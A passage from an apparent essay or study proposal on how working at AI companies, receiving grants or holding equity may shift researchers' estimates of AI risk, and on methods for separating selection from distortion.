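The people who joined companies were already six points more worried than their colleagues at universities before they arrived, which is selection. If they had then followed the same trend as those colleagues, their average estimate would have risen to 16 percent. It was 11 percent instead, so joining a company apparently lowered it by five points, which is distortion. A survey taken only at the end would suggest that employers made almost no difference, because the averages by then were 11 percent at companies and 10 percent at universities.

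The researchers should also compare public statements with anonymous answers. If people who join a company still estimate 16 percent anonymously but stop mentioning the danger in public, the company has affected what they say without changing what they think. The study could also follow people who move to charities that work on AI risk, to see whether their estimates rise.

The results could still mislead, because people choose when to move. Someone already growing less worried about AI may be more willing to take a job at a lab. Grant competitions offer a fairer comparison. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, the teams that narrowly won were probably much like those that narrowly lost. If the winners' later papers treated the danger as more serious than the losers' papers did, the grant would be a likely cause. One competition has too few close decisions to give a reliable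 result, so researchers would need scores from several, including the scores of rejected applicants, which funders seldom publish.

Anthropic's stock market listing could help separate the effect of equity from the effect of salary. Employees who sell their shares keep the same job but have less to lose if the company does badly. Researchers could check whether these employees become more outspoken about AI risk, although those who had already lost faith in the company might be the first to sell.
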